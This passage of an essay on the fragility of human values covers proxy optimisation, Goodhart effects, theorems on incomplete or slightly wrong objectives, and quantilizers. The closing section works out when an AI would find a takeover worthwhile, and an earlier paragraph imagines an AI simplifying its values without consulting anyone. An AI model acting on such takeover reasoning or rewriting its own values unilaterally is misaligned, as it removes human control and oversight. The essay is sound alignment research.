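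They conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which say what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions all the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that if a student picks Brown University over Penn State, people assume that she liked the small classes, not that she chose Brown because it comes first in the alphabet. Abbeel and Ng also make a normative assumption when they assume that the expert is trying to obtain a high reward. If the expert were trying to obtain a low one, more demonstrations would only make the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

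The problem may therefore be a lack of assumptions rather than a lack of data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. If those are inborn, their length is limited, because they have to fit into the roughly 80 megabytes of the genome that matter, along with the instructions for everything else in the body.

A receiver might also already have the necessary assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that someone could invent a programming language in which the sensible account is the single digit 0. That would be cheating, because it hides the assumptions in the language. But a language model trained on millions of people's explanations of one another is a little like that language. When Wojtowicz and colleagues asked a model to explain choices in words, its explanations were reasonable. A developer who relies on them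 still makes the normative assumption that how people explain one another is a good guide to what they want.

### Whether reflection would make values simpler

So far, x in K(x | y) has been the values people have now. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, has asked whether the values people would hold after long reflection might be simpler. Yudkowsky lists boredom and sympathy among the values that must not go missing. Wei Dai agreed that he gets bored, but he saw no clear reason to turn the emotion into a preference about the future, and he sometimes wished he got bored less easily. When he asked himself why he disliked the thought of a future in which everyone enjoyed the same thing forever, he found only a dislike of things that are too easy. He suspected this came from wanting other people to think he liked a challenge, which did not seem a good basis for deciding the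 future.

Wei Dai was asking how much of the detail in a human brain counts as part of a person's values. One reply was that simple values are rare among all possible values, so expecting the brain's enormous amount of detail to reduce to a short rule is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. This argument makes simple values surprising if all the detail counts, but it doesn't establish how much does. Not everything in a brain is a value. A person with Tourette's syndrome who swears involuntarily need not value swearing, and the detail that makes some people prone to gambling addiction might disappear from their values if they thought about it.

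Reflection might also lead people to different values. Someone who starts by guarding against oversimplifying their values may keep boredom and sympathy, while someone who starts by distrusting every feeling they can't justify may lose both. The length of the final description would then depend partly on how a person chose to reflect.

Even if the final answer about human values is short, nobody knows it yet. A developer who wanted to pass on human values today would have to include people's present uncertainty and their ways of resolving it, which could take a long description. Wei Dai replied that the possibility of a simple answer still affects what people should do, because they could spend a few decades looking for it and then write it directly into a machine.

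An AI might also simplify the values it receives. The essay *Value systematization* uses its title to mean replacing a set of values with simpler ones that apply more widely. It notes that deep learning seems to favour simple solutions, which is the standard explanation for grokking, where a neural network seems to stop improving and then, after further training, suddenly gets much better at new cases. Sidgwick did something similar when he explained the value of honesty, knowledge and beauty by the happiness they produce. People can reject his argument if it leaves out something they care about, but an AI that simplified its values without consulting anyone might drop that thing and treat the result as an improvement.

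## What happens when one value is left out

Premise 4 of the exact-copy argument is that losing or altering any one part of human values ruins the result. Loss is the simpler case, because the agent gives no weight to one part and gets everything else right. *Value is Fragile* describes three minds like this. These thought experiments can suggest how much would be lost, but not how likely anyone is to build such a mind.

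### Three minds with something missing

The first mind has almost all human morals and metamorals but lacks boredom. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time.

Removing boredom alone would probably not produce Yudkowsky's result, a mind that repeats its favourite experience forever, because other human values also give it reasons to move on. People value discovery, and nobody can discover the same thing twice without forgetting it in between. They also want to finish what they start, watch their children grow up and hear jokes they haven't heard before. To get Yudkowsky's result, one would have to remove these values too, or reduce each of them to a feeling that the mind can replay.

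Forethought describes a related case that is harder to dismiss, a future made up almost entirely of identical lives, each designed to be as good as a life can be. Each life could contain discoveries, friendships and new jokes. Only the variety between lives would be missing, and nothing in any single life would draw attention to its absence, so variety could be lost without losing the other values. But people disagree about how bad that would be, and someone who thinks a future's value is the sum of the value of the lives in it would say that nothing of value was missing.

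Yudkowsky's second mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. He says the future would be good if the mind pursued both the feelings and the things themselves.

Knowledge, love, friendship and achievement all involve something outside the person who has them, so producing this mind would require getting many entries on a list of values wrong in the same way, not just leaving one out. A single cause could produce all of these errors. If a developer taught a system every value by asking people how satisfied they felt, the system might learn to care about satisfaction each time, and no correct entry would be left to expose the mistake.

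Some philosophers would not consider it a mistake to leave out every value except happiness. Forethought imagines a future full of "happiness machines", which live in bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. If knowledge and friendship are good in themselves, that future loses almost everything of value. But if only experience matters, a future of striving and friendship wastes resources that could have supported happiness machines. The two theories mostly have the same practical implications today, because health and education tend to improve both people's experiences and the rest of their lives. Their implications would be very different for a civilisation that could design new kinds of beings.

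The third mind values everything people value except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but no one is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

This omission would also remove many other values. Pleasure and relief from pain are experiences, and Moore thought that beauty was worth little if nobody was aware of it, so a mind that valued any of these would need conscious beings. A mistake of fact is easier to imagine. A mind with every human value might still fill the universe with unconscious machines that talk about their happiness, if it thought that anything that talks about being happy is happy.

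Many other values include real discoveries and conscious experience, so these two are not separate entries in a list. They are hard to lose by deleting one entry, but a mistake about either would damage many values at once.

### Three goods and thirty units

How much an omission costs also depends on how the remaining values combine. Suppose an agent has 30 units of resources to divide among three goods, and its proxy leaves out the third. It spends 15 units on each of the first two goods and nothing on the third. What that is worth to people depends on the rule that turns amounts of the goods into value:

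| Rule for value | Best possible result | Result under the proxy | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three amounts | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Sum of their square roots | 9.49 | 7.75 | 82% |
| Product of the three amounts | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

The best results in the last two rows come from spending 10 units on each good. With the plain sum, a unit spent on one good fully makes up for a unit not spent on another. Every way of spending all 30 units is therefore equally good, and leaving one good out does not lower the total.

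When the value of each good is the square root of its quantity, each extra unit adds less than the one before. The agent wastes some of its budget on extra units of the two remaining goods, but those goods still provide a decent amount of value. The loss shrinks as the number of goods grows, to about half a percent of total value with 100 goods.

A product behaves like the volume of a box, which is length times width times height. A box with no height holds nothing, however long and wide it is. Likewise, a product of 100 goods is zero if any one of them is zero.

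Leaving out one good does more damage the less the others can replace it. Some goods need one another, as in Moore's organic unities, such as a beautiful painting and someone to look at it. These goods are connected in an obvious sense, and their connection makes values more fragile.

Forethought thinks the value of the future is roughly a product of many factors, including its size, the variety of lives in it and how people treat digital minds. If nine factors were perfect and the tenth were at a tenth of its best level, the future would lose 90% of its value. Multiplying seems right for some factors. A future with twice as many equally good lives might well be twice as good, and one with no conscious beings might be worth nothing. But it seems wrong for others, such as music, which most people would be sorry to lose, though few would say that a world without it was worthless. A rule that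 fits these judgements better would multiply a few essential factors by a sum of many ordinary goods. Leaving out an essential factor would then be a disaster, but leaving out an ordinary good would only reduce the total, which fits Yudkowsky's milder claim of 2009.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out general conditions under which an omission leads to disaster. They first presented the paper at the 2020 conference of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Their model has these parts:

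- The state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, such as the amount of happiness or beauty. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- Human utility U depends on all L attributes, and more of any attribute is always better.
- Resources are limited. A cost function C rises with every attribute, and a state is affordable only if C is zero or less.
- The agent's proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as it will go.

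Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the agent could lower one of those attributes further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

The plain sum shows that this need not be bad, and the second theorem gives the condition under which it is. The condition is that for every utility level u, setting aside the lowest possible levels for now, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. This means roughly that the set has an edge in every direction and includes its edges, so changing the world far enough in any one direction eventually leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than u. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any outcome, however terrible, the agent will end up doing at least that badly, provided that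 some ignored attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy allows the agent to avoid this.

The plain sum fails the condition. An agent could add 1,000 units of the first good and take away 1,000 units of the third without changing the cost or the total, and it could keep doing this forever. The condition tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less or costs more than the one before.

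Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, so at that limit, raising one attribute requires giving up more and more of the others. The best possible site has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the site is optimized only for revenue and engagement, and nothing can fall below zero, it ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. A site that began with 2 and 4 of the measured attributes and 6 each of diversity and well-being would have fallen from 18. In their simulation, total utility rises at first, levels off and then drops, whichever two attributes the designers measure.

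That site still has 71% of the best possible total, so the loss is not a disaster. The theorem predicts a disaster only when an ignored attribute can fall very far, as the well-being of people or animals might if an agent were indifferent to their suffering.

The model also assumes that the agent always wants more of the goods it values. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020) thought this assumption was "doing a lot of work". If the agent in the three-goods example wanted exactly 12 units each of the first two goods, it would have no reason to take the last 6 units away from the third.

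### Neth's critique

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) accepts that incomplete proxies are dangerous but thinks compactness is the wrong explanation. Neth calls them subset proxies because they depend on only a subset of what matters. For example, a university department that rewards staff for the number of papers they publish may get better research for a while, and then many near-identical papers. A proxy can also include everything that matters but weigh it wrongly, or track something that only correlates with what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model was not built for either case.

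In one way, compactness is too weak to explain the failure. In Neth's example, value is the sum of two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, and the possible states are those where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. An agent that maximises only happiness reaches about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This lowers value from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 units of each, but raises it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if the world started with 2 units of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why the first is a failure. The theorem shows only that there would be great harm if beauty could fall far enough, and here it can't.

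Compactness is also too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth takes the same example and converts every total into a number between 0 and 1, without changing how the states rank. The agent acts as it did before, and beauty still disappears, but compactness no longer holds. Since whether compactness holds depends on the choice of scale, it can't be the reason that people end up worse off.

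Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds when at least one ignored attribute is above its lowest level in the best feasible state. An agent that fully maximises the proxy will then miss that state. Actual Balance holds when some ignored attribute is above its lowest level now, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its lowest level is worse than the present. The agent will then eventually make things worse than they are today.

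These conditions fit the three-goods example well. The plain sum fails Minimal Balance because a best result can involve spending nothing on the third good. The sum of square roots meets it, but whether it meets Actual Balance depends on the starting point. A world with 5 units of each good is worth 6.71, so an agent that raises this to 7.75 has helped, even though it destroyed the third good. A world with 8 units of each is worth 8.49, so the same agent has done harm by lowering this to 7.75. The product meets both conditions if the world starts with some of every good.

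Actual Balance is a modest assumption about any value that people have already partly achieved and would not trade away. But it doesn't imply that the loss is large, so it doesn't establish premise 4, that the result is ruined. Neth's conditions also concern only where the agent ends up, not how long it takes to get there.

### Protecting what the proxy ignores

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to have the agent keep every ignored attribute at its current level. Suppose value is the product of the amounts of three goods, and the world starts with 5 units of each, for a value of 125. An agent that leaves the third good alone can divide the other 25 of 30 available units equally between the first two. The value is then 12.5 × 12.5 × 5, or about 781 out of a possible 1,000, instead of zero.

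The other remedy is for people to give the agent a new proxy at regular intervals, or switch it off. This doesn't help against an agent that will destroy any amount of an ignored attribute for a tiny gain, because people would have to switch it off at once. But if the agent wastes nothing and works slowly enough for people to react, they can guarantee progress by building each new proxy from the attributes where a small increase would then add the most utility for the resources it uses.

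Combining the remedies works better still. At each step, people tell the agent to trade off the attribute that currently matters most against the one that matters least, and to leave the others unchanged. In the product example, the third good matters most once the agent has reached 12.5, 12.5 and 5. If the agent then splits the 17.5 units of the first and third goods equally, the result is worth about 957. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, repeating such steps leads to the best possible state.

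The combined remedy depends on people knowing what they left out. As Neth points out, people use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters, and someone who could measure how much each attribute mattered at every moment would hardly need a proxy. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected to freezing the ignored attributes even where possible. An agent required to hold a growing tree at its present height would have to keep cutting it.

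Neth suggests a less demanding policy of letting the agent work until things start getting worse, then stopping it and looking for a better proxy. People would only need to know whether life was improving overall. That can still be hard to judge, since the harm may take years to appear or may have some other cause. The policy also requires an agent that lets people stop it.

### Adding a small error to the right goal

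Stuart Armstrong, Mindermann's co-author, argues in *On the fragility of values* that values are fragile while someone is writing them down but fairly robust afterwards. His example is a utility function U with a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. U equals its lowest component, so that none of them goes missing. If a programmer forgets autonomy, the agent has no reason to raise it above zero, and U will probably be zero too.

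Suppose the programmer gets U right but accidentally adds another goal, W, which is always between 0 and 1. Armstrong points out that an agent maximising U + W will get within one unit of the highest possible U. Giving up more than one unit of U would always lower the total, because W can't rise by more than one. If the best possible world scores 1,000, people lose at most a thousandth of that value because of the mistake.

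An agent with a good goal and a bad one may spend all of its resources on the bad one. If it gets two points for every tonne of steel it turns into paperclips and one point for every tonne it turns into hospital beds, it will make only paperclips. Armstrong's result does not rule this out, because it depends on three assumptions: the agent has the whole of U, the bad goal has a strict limit, and that limit is small compared with what is at stake in U.

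Leaving one word out of a description can change the function it describes by a very large amount, so an omission may or may not meet the last assumption. When value is the sum of square roots, leaving out the third good is equivalent to adding an error between −5.48 and 0. Armstrong's reasoning then guarantees a loss of no more than 5.48, and the actual loss is 1.74. When value is a product, the error ranges over more than 1,000 units, which is more than there is to lose, so the guarantee is useless.

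Most objections in the comments were about the first half of the argument. One commenter pointed out that an agent maximising the lowest component might have to refuse a plan that multiplied 999 components by a thousand and reduced one by 0.001%. That is true if the reduced component is already the lowest, and few people would want an agent to decide that way. Another commenter thought that a function missing only autonomy was still much closer to U than a paperclip maximiser's. Taking the minimum hides this difference because both worlds score zero.

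Another reader argued that a value need not disappear just because nobody is maximising it, since the modern world produces enormous amounts of carbon dioxide without trying to. The reply was that carbon dioxide is unusual, because industry mass-produces only a few of all the possible molecules. That is a fair answer for molecules picked at random, but values are not random. An agent that wanted people to make discoveries and have lasting friendships would have to keep them alive, reasonably healthy and free to talk to one another, whether or not it valued health or free speech. In the product example, even 1 unit of the third good, produced as a by-product, would raise the result from 0 to about 210.

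The same reader suspected that autonomy was only an instrumental value, in which case leaving it out would do no harm. A libertarian answered that he valued it for its own sake. A similar dispute arose in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay. One commenter noted that the chess computer Deep Blue judged positions with a function of about 8,000 parts, and that engineers who lost them all could build an equally good replacement if they knew the aim was to win. Another replied that if Deep Blue had loved those parts for their own sake, then even with an equally good replacement, losing them would have been a disaster for it.

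## What happens when every value is slightly wrong

The mind without boredom that Yudkowsky describes lacks one value and has all the others right. A system that learns from examples is more likely to get many values nearly right. It might care slightly too much about comfort and slightly too little about truth. According to premise 4 of the exact-copy argument, sensitivity to error, altering any part of human values ruins the result, so the premise covers this case too.

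In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the AI safety researcher Katja Grace (2022) thinks the usual examples, in which one feature is left out, involve the wrong kind of mistake. A face without a nose no longer looks human, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs don't leave out noses. Almost none of the generated faces Grace had seen on one website looked badly wrong, though one was made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Grace guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now.

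Grace also asks for an example of a value function that a system could plausibly learn from a lot of human data and that would still be disastrous. A function that values satisfaction a little more than joy doesn't sound disastrous.

Yudkowsky also expects that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly (quoted in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism*, 2024). That could well be true of a very short definition, where one changed byte can alter the meaning of everything after it. But a learner doesn't copy a definition byte by byte, so its mistakes need not have that effect.

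### What counts as slightly wrong

A common reply to Grace is that a face generator produces typical faces, while an agent under strong optimisation pressure looks for whatever scores highest. The agent's search is more like looking for the picture that a face detector scores as most face-like. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a vision network, they often get noise and patterns that mean nothing to a person, although the network handles ordinary photographs well. A system could likewise judge familiar situations correctly but still give its highest score to something strange.

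John Wentworth objected to an earlier version of Grace's argument, saying that "slightly" has no meaning without a measure of distance. The instructions "resuscitate" and "do not resuscitate" differ by only two words but have opposite consequences. Two descriptions of human values that seem similar to a person might be far apart in an AI's internal representation, or the other way round, and nobody knows how to write down the measure that people use.

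Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that machine learning seems good at finding suitable measures of distance, and predicted that vision systems with richer data would end up with roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values, and thought that an AI system nobody could verify was useless for safety. An engineer designing the world's largest bridge would not rely on the fact that earlier bridges had stayed up. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason for engineers to be careful, but it is not enough to support the exact-copy argument, which claims that the system will fail.

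Alex Turner made a different criticism of the whole debate. He thinks fragility describes how sensitive an outcome is to a change, so it depends on what happens after the change. People who call value fragile often imagine giving a value function to a powerful maximiser and letting it run. People who disagree may be imagining many limited systems that humans keep supervising. The two groups could therefore agree on how large an error is but disagree about how much damage it would do.

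Wentworth replied that studying human values separately from any particular agent is useful because the results would apply to many scenarios. He suggested asking which measures of distance make values fragile, and then which measure matters in a given scenario. If one AI took over quickly, the measure would probably be what that AI considers similar. If AI-run companies gradually took over the economy, the measure might be what is equally profitable.

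### An error that is small everywhere

One measure of distance comes with a guarantee. Let f be the human value function and g the agent's, and suppose that f and g never differ by more than e in any state. Then an agent that maximises g loses at most 2e of human value. To prove this, call the best state for people x and the state the agent chooses y:

1. f(y) ≥ g(y) − e, because g overrates y by at most e.
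2. g(y) ≥ g(x), because the agent chose y over x.
3. g(x) ≥ f(x) − e, because g underrates x by at most e.

Combining these gives f(y) ≥ f(x) − 2e. For example, suppose a surveyor scores houses out of 100 and is never more than 3 points off. If the best house on the market deserves a 90, a buyer who picks the house the surveyor scored highest gets one that deserves at least 84.

This holds however hard the agent optimises and however many values are wrong at once. Armstrong's result about adding a small goal W to the right goal U is a special case. W lies between 0 and 1, so it affects the agent's choices no more than an error of up to half a unit in either direction, and people lose at most one unit. An agent that chooses daily can lose up to 2e each day, so the total loss grows with time, but so does the total value. Premise 4 is therefore false for errors that are small in every state.

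The guarantee fails if the error is small in most states but not all. Suppose the surveyor scores 9,999 out of 10,000 houses perfectly but gives a worthless ruin 100 points. The average error is only a hundredth of a point, and someone who picked a house at random would almost certainly not notice it, but a buyer who picks the house with the highest score gets the ruin.

This is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a well-known story, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras. The number of dead cobras was a good proxy for safer streets until the bounty made breeding worthwhile. Wentworth describes Goodhart's law as a problem of generalisation, not approximation, because the proxy is good in familiar conditions but not even roughly right outside them.

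### Proxies that pass a test

Developers can't check every state of the world, so testing usually gives them the weaker kind of closeness. Cross and colleagues prove how bad a proxy can be and still pass such tests. They define an optimiser as any process, such as the Boltzmann optimiser, that concentrates probability on the states where g is highest as its power grows, without ever lowering the expected value of g.

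A proxy is catastrophic if every optimiser that pursues it, from any starting probabilities, eventually pushes expected human value to the lowest possible level. It is partially catastrophic if human value ends up at or below some chosen level η. Both definitions are demanding, because a proxy that led to ruin under only some optimisers would not count.

Their first result concerns a world with a finite number of states, where values run from 0 to 1 and the test limits the share of states in which f and g disagree. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass a test that allows even one wrong state. At the railway junction, that is one setting out of four. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, so an agent that ranks the worst crash first could pass even a test that allows disagreement in one setting in a million.

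The result is less bleak if people would be completely happy with some states. Suppose they gave the maximum score of 1.0 to the setting where both trains go straight on. The proxy could at most tie the crash with that setting, so to rank the crash first it would also have to underrate the best setting, getting two of the four settings wrong. In general, a catastrophic proxy has to misjudge every perfect state and at least one other, so values are harder to ruin if many different futures would fully satisfy them.

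The second result covers worlds that vary continuously, where the test limits how often f and g differ by more than a small tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass every such test, however strict. They build the proxy by taking the human value function, adding a very thin spike at the worst state and making a few other adjustments.

For example, suppose a single number x between 0 and 1 describes the whole world, and people value each state at exactly x. The agent's function starts at 1 when x is 0, drops to 0 by the time x reaches 0.001, and then climbs steadily to 0.99 at x = 1. It is within 0.01 of human value in more than 99.9% of states. If all states are equally likely at the start, the Boltzmann optimiser gives these results:

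| Optimising power k | Chance of ending up in the spike | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.99 |
| 500 | 13% | 0.87 |
| 700 | 52% | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 96% | 0.04 |

Up to a power of 100, the agent makes the world almost as good as it can be, and no one could predict the spike from its record.

The third result assumes that the agent cares about everything people care about, and always wants more of each thing, but may trade them off differently. The example is a restaurant run by an agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It won't waste money, so it will end up at a point where serving more meals would make customers less satisfied. Economists call these points the Pareto frontier. But the agent may choose any point on the frontier, including one where it serves as many meals as possible and nobody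 enjoys them. Cross and colleagues prove that a partially catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when people would rate some point on the frontier at η or lower.

All three results are about whether such proxies exist. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each one. Cross and colleagues say that their thin spike is "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. Machine learning tends to favour simple functions, which might make spikes rare, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. The images that most strongly activate vision networks suggest that learned functions have unexpected peaks, but they don't show that a system that had learned human values would have a peak at something terrible.

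### Getting the weights wrong

Wrong weights are probably the most natural way to get every value slightly wrong. Suppose an agent again has 30 units of resources to divide among three goods, and human value is the product of the three amounts, each raised to the power of one third. The best result is 10 units of each good, for a value of 10. An agent with the wrong exponents divides its budget in proportion to them:

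| Agent's exponents | Units of each good | Human value | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 12, 9, 9 | 9.91 | 99% |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 18, 6, 6 | 8.65 | 87% |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 24, 3, 3 | 6.00 | 60% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 30, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last row is a deletion, which ruins a product, but under the same rule small errors reduce value very little. A hill is nearly flat close to its summit, so someone who stops a few steps short loses hardly any height. Similarly, even with 100 goods, if an agent weights half of them 20% too high and the other half 20% too low, people still get 98% of the best possible value, although every weight is wrong.

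A simple sum behaves differently. Suppose that human value is 2a + b, the agent maximises a + 2b, and there are enough resources for 30 units in total. People would want 30 units of a, worth 60, but the agent produces 30 units of b, worth 30, so half the value is lost. Swapping weights of 2 and 1 is a large error, though. If the true weights were 1.01 and 1, the agent would still produce no a after the swap, but people would lose only about 1% of the value.

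The shape of the limits matters too. In Neth's example, each extra unit of happiness or beauty takes more to produce than the last. If people care twice as much about happiness as about beauty and the agent reverses the weights, it still provides plenty of both and achieves 90% of the best possible value. An agent that weighted the two equally, as someone who didn't know the true weights might, would achieve 98%.

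As with omissions, whether a weighting error makes things worse than they are now depends on where the world starts. *Constructing Goodhart* gives the example of a factory that rewards workers for the number of nails they make. This may help at first if the factory is needlessly perfectionist, but it does harm once managers push past the best balance between quantity and quality.

Small errors in weights therefore seem to do little harm if the agent has the right list of goods and understands each of them. But the agent might give kindness the right weight and still be slightly wrong about what kindness is, for example by taking it to be whatever makes people say thank you.

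### Why the best cases diverge

Thanks and kindness usually go together, but the case with the most thanks is probably not the case with the most kindness. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) distinguishes regressional problems, in which an agent that optimises a proxy also optimises the difference between the proxy and the goal, from extremal ones, in which the proxy and the goal are no longer related in the same way at extreme values.

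An entrance exam illustrates the regressional kind. Suppose that marks depend equally on ability and luck, and both follow a bell curve. The candidate with the highest mark out of 1,000 will probably be both able and lucky. On average, that candidate's ability is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, while the ablest candidate's is about 3.2. With a million candidates, the figures are 3.4 and 4.9. Choosing from more candidates therefore gets the college an abler one on average, though usually not the ablest.

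Now suppose a computer fault also replaces one mark in 1,000 with a random number up to a million. A college that takes the top candidate out of ten will rarely be affected. A college that takes the top candidate out of 10,000 will almost certainly get someone whose mark was replaced, and who is, on average, no more able than a candidate picked at random, so in this case searching harder makes the result worse.

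Carlsmith thinks this extremal problem is the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility. A slightly wrong value function may agree well with the right one over the states an agent usually considers. But strong optimisation searches a much larger space, and if the two functions are unrelated there, the state the agent ranks highest will be about as worthless to people as one picked at random. Carlsmith adds that the argument still needs an explanation of when and why the two functions would stop being related.

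In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to show that a bad result is the normal one. They treat both human values and the workings of the world as unknown. Under their assumptions, a proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about human values before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. Here p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the ways the world might be, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

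If p is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 and maximising an unrelated goal yields about 0.01, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which would be easy to provide. But Marklund and colleagues expect the real number to be enormous. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, they suggest that fully describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes because most would turn out to be unattainable.

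The theorem assumes that knowing the worth of one outcome tells you nothing about the worth of any other. This is like premise 2, independence, applied to outcomes instead of values, and it is very implausible. Someone who knows that a blackout in Leeds would be bad can infer that one in Bradford would be bad too. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes come in groups of equal worth, and argue that this would hardly help. But their argument assumes that if an agent can't reach one outcome in a group, it can't reach any of them. In a large group, such as all the futures in which the lights stay on, an agent could nearly always reach at least one outcome.

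### Limiting the search

Marklund and colleagues also prove that moderate optimisation can be better than either no optimisation or extreme optimisation. A robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over, which is useless but safe, while a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world. A robot that pursues a proxy containing very little information can still do better than the untrained one, as long as it does not pursue the proxy too hard.

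Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, are one way to limit optimisation. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring plans, such as the best 10%, instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. The plans come from a source that people consider reasonably safe, such as things a human might do. With a 10% cutoff, no plan can become more than ten times as likely as it was in that source. If one plan in 10,000 from the source would be a disaster, the chance of a disaster is therefore at most one in 1,000, however much the proxy score overstates the value of disastrous plans.

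In the one-number world with a thin spike, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of states gets an expected human value of about 0.95, with about a 0.1% chance of landing in the spike. A maximiser of the same function gets 0. But a quantilizer that picked from only the top 0.001% of states would do no better than the maximiser, because all of those states are in the spike.

This supports Turner's claim that fragility depends on how the agent acts. But a quantilizer gives up some value, and a small risk in each choice adds up over thousands of important choices. It is also only as safe as the plans it starts from. If people have already done everything in those plans, it may never find a cure or a future that nobody has imagined.

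Competition might also push developers towards agents that optimise harder, though Grace thinks the incentives are mixed. Customers have a reason to avoid strong optimisation of a slightly wrong goal if it causes them trouble, just as many employers prefer a worker who follows the rules to one who pursues the company's success by unexpected means. But customers would care less about harm to other people, so the market would probably still produce more optimisation than is good for society.

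### Other people's values

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith proposes a test of the view that tiny differences in values ruin everything. No two people have exactly the same values, so if an AI with slightly wrong values would create a worthless future, almost any human with the same power would too.

Yudkowsky's examples raise this problem. He thinks a future that repeats one perfect experience, or one of bliss without contact with reality, would be nearly worthless. Some of Carlsmith's friends think such futures would be good. Even two people who want to fill the universe with pleasure might disagree slightly about which pleasure is best. Taken far enough, the argument implies that a person shouldn't trust their own future self, whose values might change after reading a book or falling in love.

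People who agree about everyday life may disagree about extreme cases. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With much more power, the utilitarian might replace people with efficient systems for producing pleasure, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might see the other's future as a terrible loss. The writer Scott Alexander compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, which share a route for several stops and then end up on opposite sides of the map.

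Carlsmith thinks plenty of humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. Some people might instead accept that they could trust nobody else with the future, which is a consistent position, but few people believe it.

A more appealing reply is that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough, so fragility would apply to AI systems but not to other humans. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient claim that nobody has yet defended. Even if it is true, an AI that started with nearly human values might reach the same conclusions, in which case fragility would not apply to it either.

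Even if people differ from one another much less than they would from an AI, the target is still a range of values. Grace calls this range a region and argues that a future run by an AI whose values fell inside it would be no worse, on average, than one controlled by other people. The questions are then how large this harmless region is and whether training can produce values inside it.

Many values may also be easy to satisfy. If most of what people want takes only a small share of the universe's resources, they can all have it, even if they disagree about how to use the rest. People may also care about others getting what they want, in which case a stranger's ideal future would include something for everyone. Developers could try to give AI systems both features without copying any person's values exactly.

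Carlsmith suggests that the danger comes largely from giving anyone complete control. People with different values live together tolerably well because laws, rivals and their own limits stop any of them from remaking the world. One reader of the essay added that population growth constantly adds people with different values, and hardly anyone thinks this makes their own life worse. But a balance of power protects only those who have some power. If a thousand AI systems shared the world and none of them cared about people, the differences between their goals would do little to protect us.

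The test shows that someone who fears every slight difference in an AI's values needs to explain why the same differences between people are less dangerous. It does not prove that small errors are harmless.

### Fragility and the motive to seize power

In a later essay, Carlsmith separates what an AI would do with the world from whether it would try to take control. Yudkowsky's thesis is about what happens after a takeover. It doesn't imply that an AI with slightly wrong values would attempt one.

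An AI also doesn't need very different values to have a motive for taking over. Suppose an AI could take over easily and with almost no risk, and considered a future run by people 99% as good as one it ran itself. It might still take over for the last 1%, unless it objected to the act of taking over. Even an AI with exactly the right values might do so, although people would presumably like the result better.

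Fragility matters more when a takeover would be difficult, because if people would find the AI's ideal future worthless, the AI might find theirs worthless too. Suppose the AI values its ideal future at 1 and a failed takeover at 0. If it values a future run by people at 0.99, trying to take over makes sense only if the chance of success is above 99%, but if it values that future at 0.05, a 6% chance is enough.

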